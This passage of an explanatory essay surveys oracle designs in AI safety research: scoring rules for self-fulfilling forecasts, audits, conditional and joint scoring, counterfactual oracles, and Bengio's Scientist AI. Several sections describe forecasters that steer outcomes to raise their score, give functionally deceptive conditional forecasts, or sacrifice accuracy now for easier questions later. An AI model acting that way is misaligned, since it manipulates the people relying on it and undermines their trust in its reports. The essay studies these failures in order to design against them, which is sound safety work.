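The rule that guarantees this accuracy penalizes errors unevenly. When *k* is 50, it penalizes a small error near a forecast of two-thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. A model trained on this rule might learn to forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem.

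An honest forecaster can still favor one outcome over another. In the bank-run example, the best forecast under the rule with *k* = 50 is about 93 percent, and the true chance is about 92 percent. If the designer reverses the rule so that the stakes grow with the chance of no run, the best forecast is about 9 percent and the true chance is about 10 percent. Both rules reward nearly accurate forecasts, but the designer's choice between them may determine whether the bank fails.

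With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee errors as small as the designer likes. When forecasts have only a little influence, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. With two outcomes, the possible forecasts lie on a line, and a rule can make the penalty for inaccuracy rise with the reward for influence everywhere on that line. With three outcomes, the forecasts fill a triangle, and no rule can do this in every direction at every point.

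Restricting the output can therefore make honesty possible, if the restriction is on the number of outcomes in the forecast rather than the number of signals. A forecast about two outcomes can take any value from 0 to 100 percent, so it allows many more signals than a choice among three words. The result applies only to forecasters that maximize their expected score, and the designer needs to know the limit on their influence.

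A company could also change how the forecaster learns, by repeatedly retraining it to match the outcomes that followed its last forecast without rewarding it for having influenced them. In the bank-run example, a program that starts with a forecast of 50 percent would next learn to forecast 47.6 percent and eventually settle at 10 percent. One that starts at 70 percent would move to 71.8 percent and settle at 90 percent. Both end up accurate, and neither program is steering the outcome to improve its score, but what happens to the bank depends on the forecast that training happened to start from.

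### Audits, conditional forecasts and competition

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds an audit that fines forecasters for misreporting, with larger expected fines for larger misreports. Chan's score is minus the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. In the example with an honest forecast of 87.5 percent, an expected fine of twice the squared misreport lowers the forecaster's best forecast from 100 percent to about 90. Larger fines bring it closer to 87.5 percent, but no finite fine makes it exactly honest as long as the forecaster also earns a proper score.

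Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount for any forecast, minus the fine. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the outcome and does best by being honest. This resembles paying an expert a salary and punishing fraud. But Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. A designer could subtract a penalty during training based on how far each forecast was from the true probability, but would need to already know that probability, which the forecast was supposed to estimate.

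Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe policymakers who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 percent. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it there are always many. So if the forecast is above 50 percent, there are few cases, and otherwise there are many. The forecaster can solve this by giving one forecast with distancing and another without it. Both can be correct, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy.

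Ordinary scoring rules can still reward false conditional forecasts, so a system that outputs only two numbers can be functionally deceptive. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The first project's true chance is 50 percent and the second's is 25 percent. Under the rule that Chan uses, an honest forecaster loses 0.25 on average, because the company chooses the first project, whose outcome is less predictable. A forecaster that falsely gives the first project a 20 percent chance and correctly gives the second 25 percent loses only 0.19 on average, because the company chooses the second. The company never tries the first project, so nobody finds out that its forecast was false.

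Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to reward the forecaster according to the company's success, which makes the honest forecasts worth 0.50 and the false ones 0.25. But this gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which designers of oracles usually want to avoid. The other is to estimate each forecast's inaccuracy separately from the outcome's unpredictability and penalize only the inaccuracy, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the company to an easier project. This estimate requires at least two results for each option the company tries, and the method still doesn't penalize false forecasts about options the company never tries.

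*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having two or more forecasters compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game. If each of two forecasters earns its own score minus the other's, steering the company toward an easier project raises both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. The paper proves that such forecasters have no incentive to influence which action the company takes, and that only zero-sum competition removes this incentive. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes even when the environment rewarded it.

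### Objections to oracles

All of these designs assume that training produces a system that pursues the reward its designers intended. Rubi and Johannes question this in an essay on the Alignment Forum. They consider an oracle that learns from historical data, where its own forecasts could not have affected the outcomes. It might learn to forecast what will happen, including how people react to the forecast, or what would happen if it made no forecast. Both policies fit the historical data equally well, so training doesn't determine which one the oracle will follow once people use it.

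The same problem arises when more than one forecast is self-fulfilling. Suppose an event would have an 80 percent chance of happening if the oracle forecast 80 percent, and a 30 percent chance if it forecast 30 percent. An oracle that maximizes its expected score would choose 80 percent, because the outcome would be more predictable. One that just reports the probabilities it estimates would have no such preference. Rubi and Johannes think training may favor the second policy, because maximizing the score takes extra calculation that brings no benefit on historical data. This is a reason for optimism, but nobody can yet verify which policy a trained system has learned.

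A similar uncertainty affects the requirement that the reward end with each answer. An oracle that learned to maximize its total accuracy over all questions would benefit from a rapid stream of easy ones, while one that learned to minimize its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. Either might give a less accurate answer now to get more favorable questions later. If answers didn't affect which questions came next during training, such an oracle could look the same there as one that learned to optimize only the current answer.

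Counterfactual oracles can also undo each other's protection against self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose two companies each have one, and both oracles forecast the same semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's. In terms of the earlier experiment, suppose readers react to either forecast in the same way and the company would earn 6 without any forecast. Each oracle then forecasts 0.7 × 6 plus 60 percent of the other's forecast, and the only consistent pair of forecasts is a self-fulfilling one, 10.5 and 10.5.

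Designers could avoid this by asking the system about a world in which nobody can build oracles. But Rubi and Johannes point out that nobody knows how to train a system to answer questions about such a world, and the answers would be less useful because that world differs so much from the real one. The system might still produce good research on AI safety, for example, but not good policies for slowing down AI development.

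The loss of usefulness is also partly a safety problem, because the design is safe only as long as users accept its inconveniences. Users of a restricted oracle can't discuss an unclear question with it, and they may be tempted to rephrase important questions and ask them repeatedly. If one answer is hidden but people have read the answer to a rephrased version, the oracle's reward again depends on their reactions.

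### Prediction-only AI in 2026

The most developed recent proposal relies on removing the incentive to deceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and outputs the probability that it is true. Each output is a single number, but this does little to limit what users can learn, because they can ask about almost anything as often as they like.

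Bengio and colleagues want training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that a forecast's effects on the world never influence which forecasts training reinforces. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its developers must not choose between versions by comparing their accuracy after release, because this would reward versions that made the world easier to predict. The Predictor can still forecast how people would react to its answers, but training does not reward it for producing a particular reaction.

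The training data also separate facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company calls its product safe. The data record that the company made the statement, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating people who exaggerate, flatter or lie. The paper presents the Predictor as one part of a wider system of safety checks.

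The proposal handles self-fulfilling forecasts outside the Predictor. In the bank-run example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of a run after each possible published forecast. Another program, the scaffold, would choose whether to publish 10, 60 or 90 percent, using criteria that people can inspect. It could choose 10 percent because that forecast is least likely to ruin the bank. Someone still has to decide which outcome is better, but that decision is explicit rather than a side effect of the scoring rule. A guardrail also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

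The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. This probability is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with any given level of error, and C is the most that training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, for example, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harmful effects. But they don't measure either number for a real system, so the theorem shows what they would need to establish and can't yet show that the system is safe.

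The theorem also covers only part of the problem. A single, nearly accurate forecast can start a bank run, so safety in such cases depends on the guardrail and the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several Predictors to future work, although such interactions defeat a pair of counterfactual oracles. They also specify what separating facts from claims must achieve, but give no finished method for it.

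LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act. It proposes limiting goals and the ability to act while making the system as intelligent as possible. A low-bandwidth oracle mainly limits the ability to act, and a counterfactual oracle mainly limits what the system can gain by acting.

Many users, however, want a system that can act. In a summary of a 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin calls this the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently, and reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor can be the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The Predictor in such an agent would still output only probabilities, but the scaffold could turn them into any action the guardrail allowed. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.
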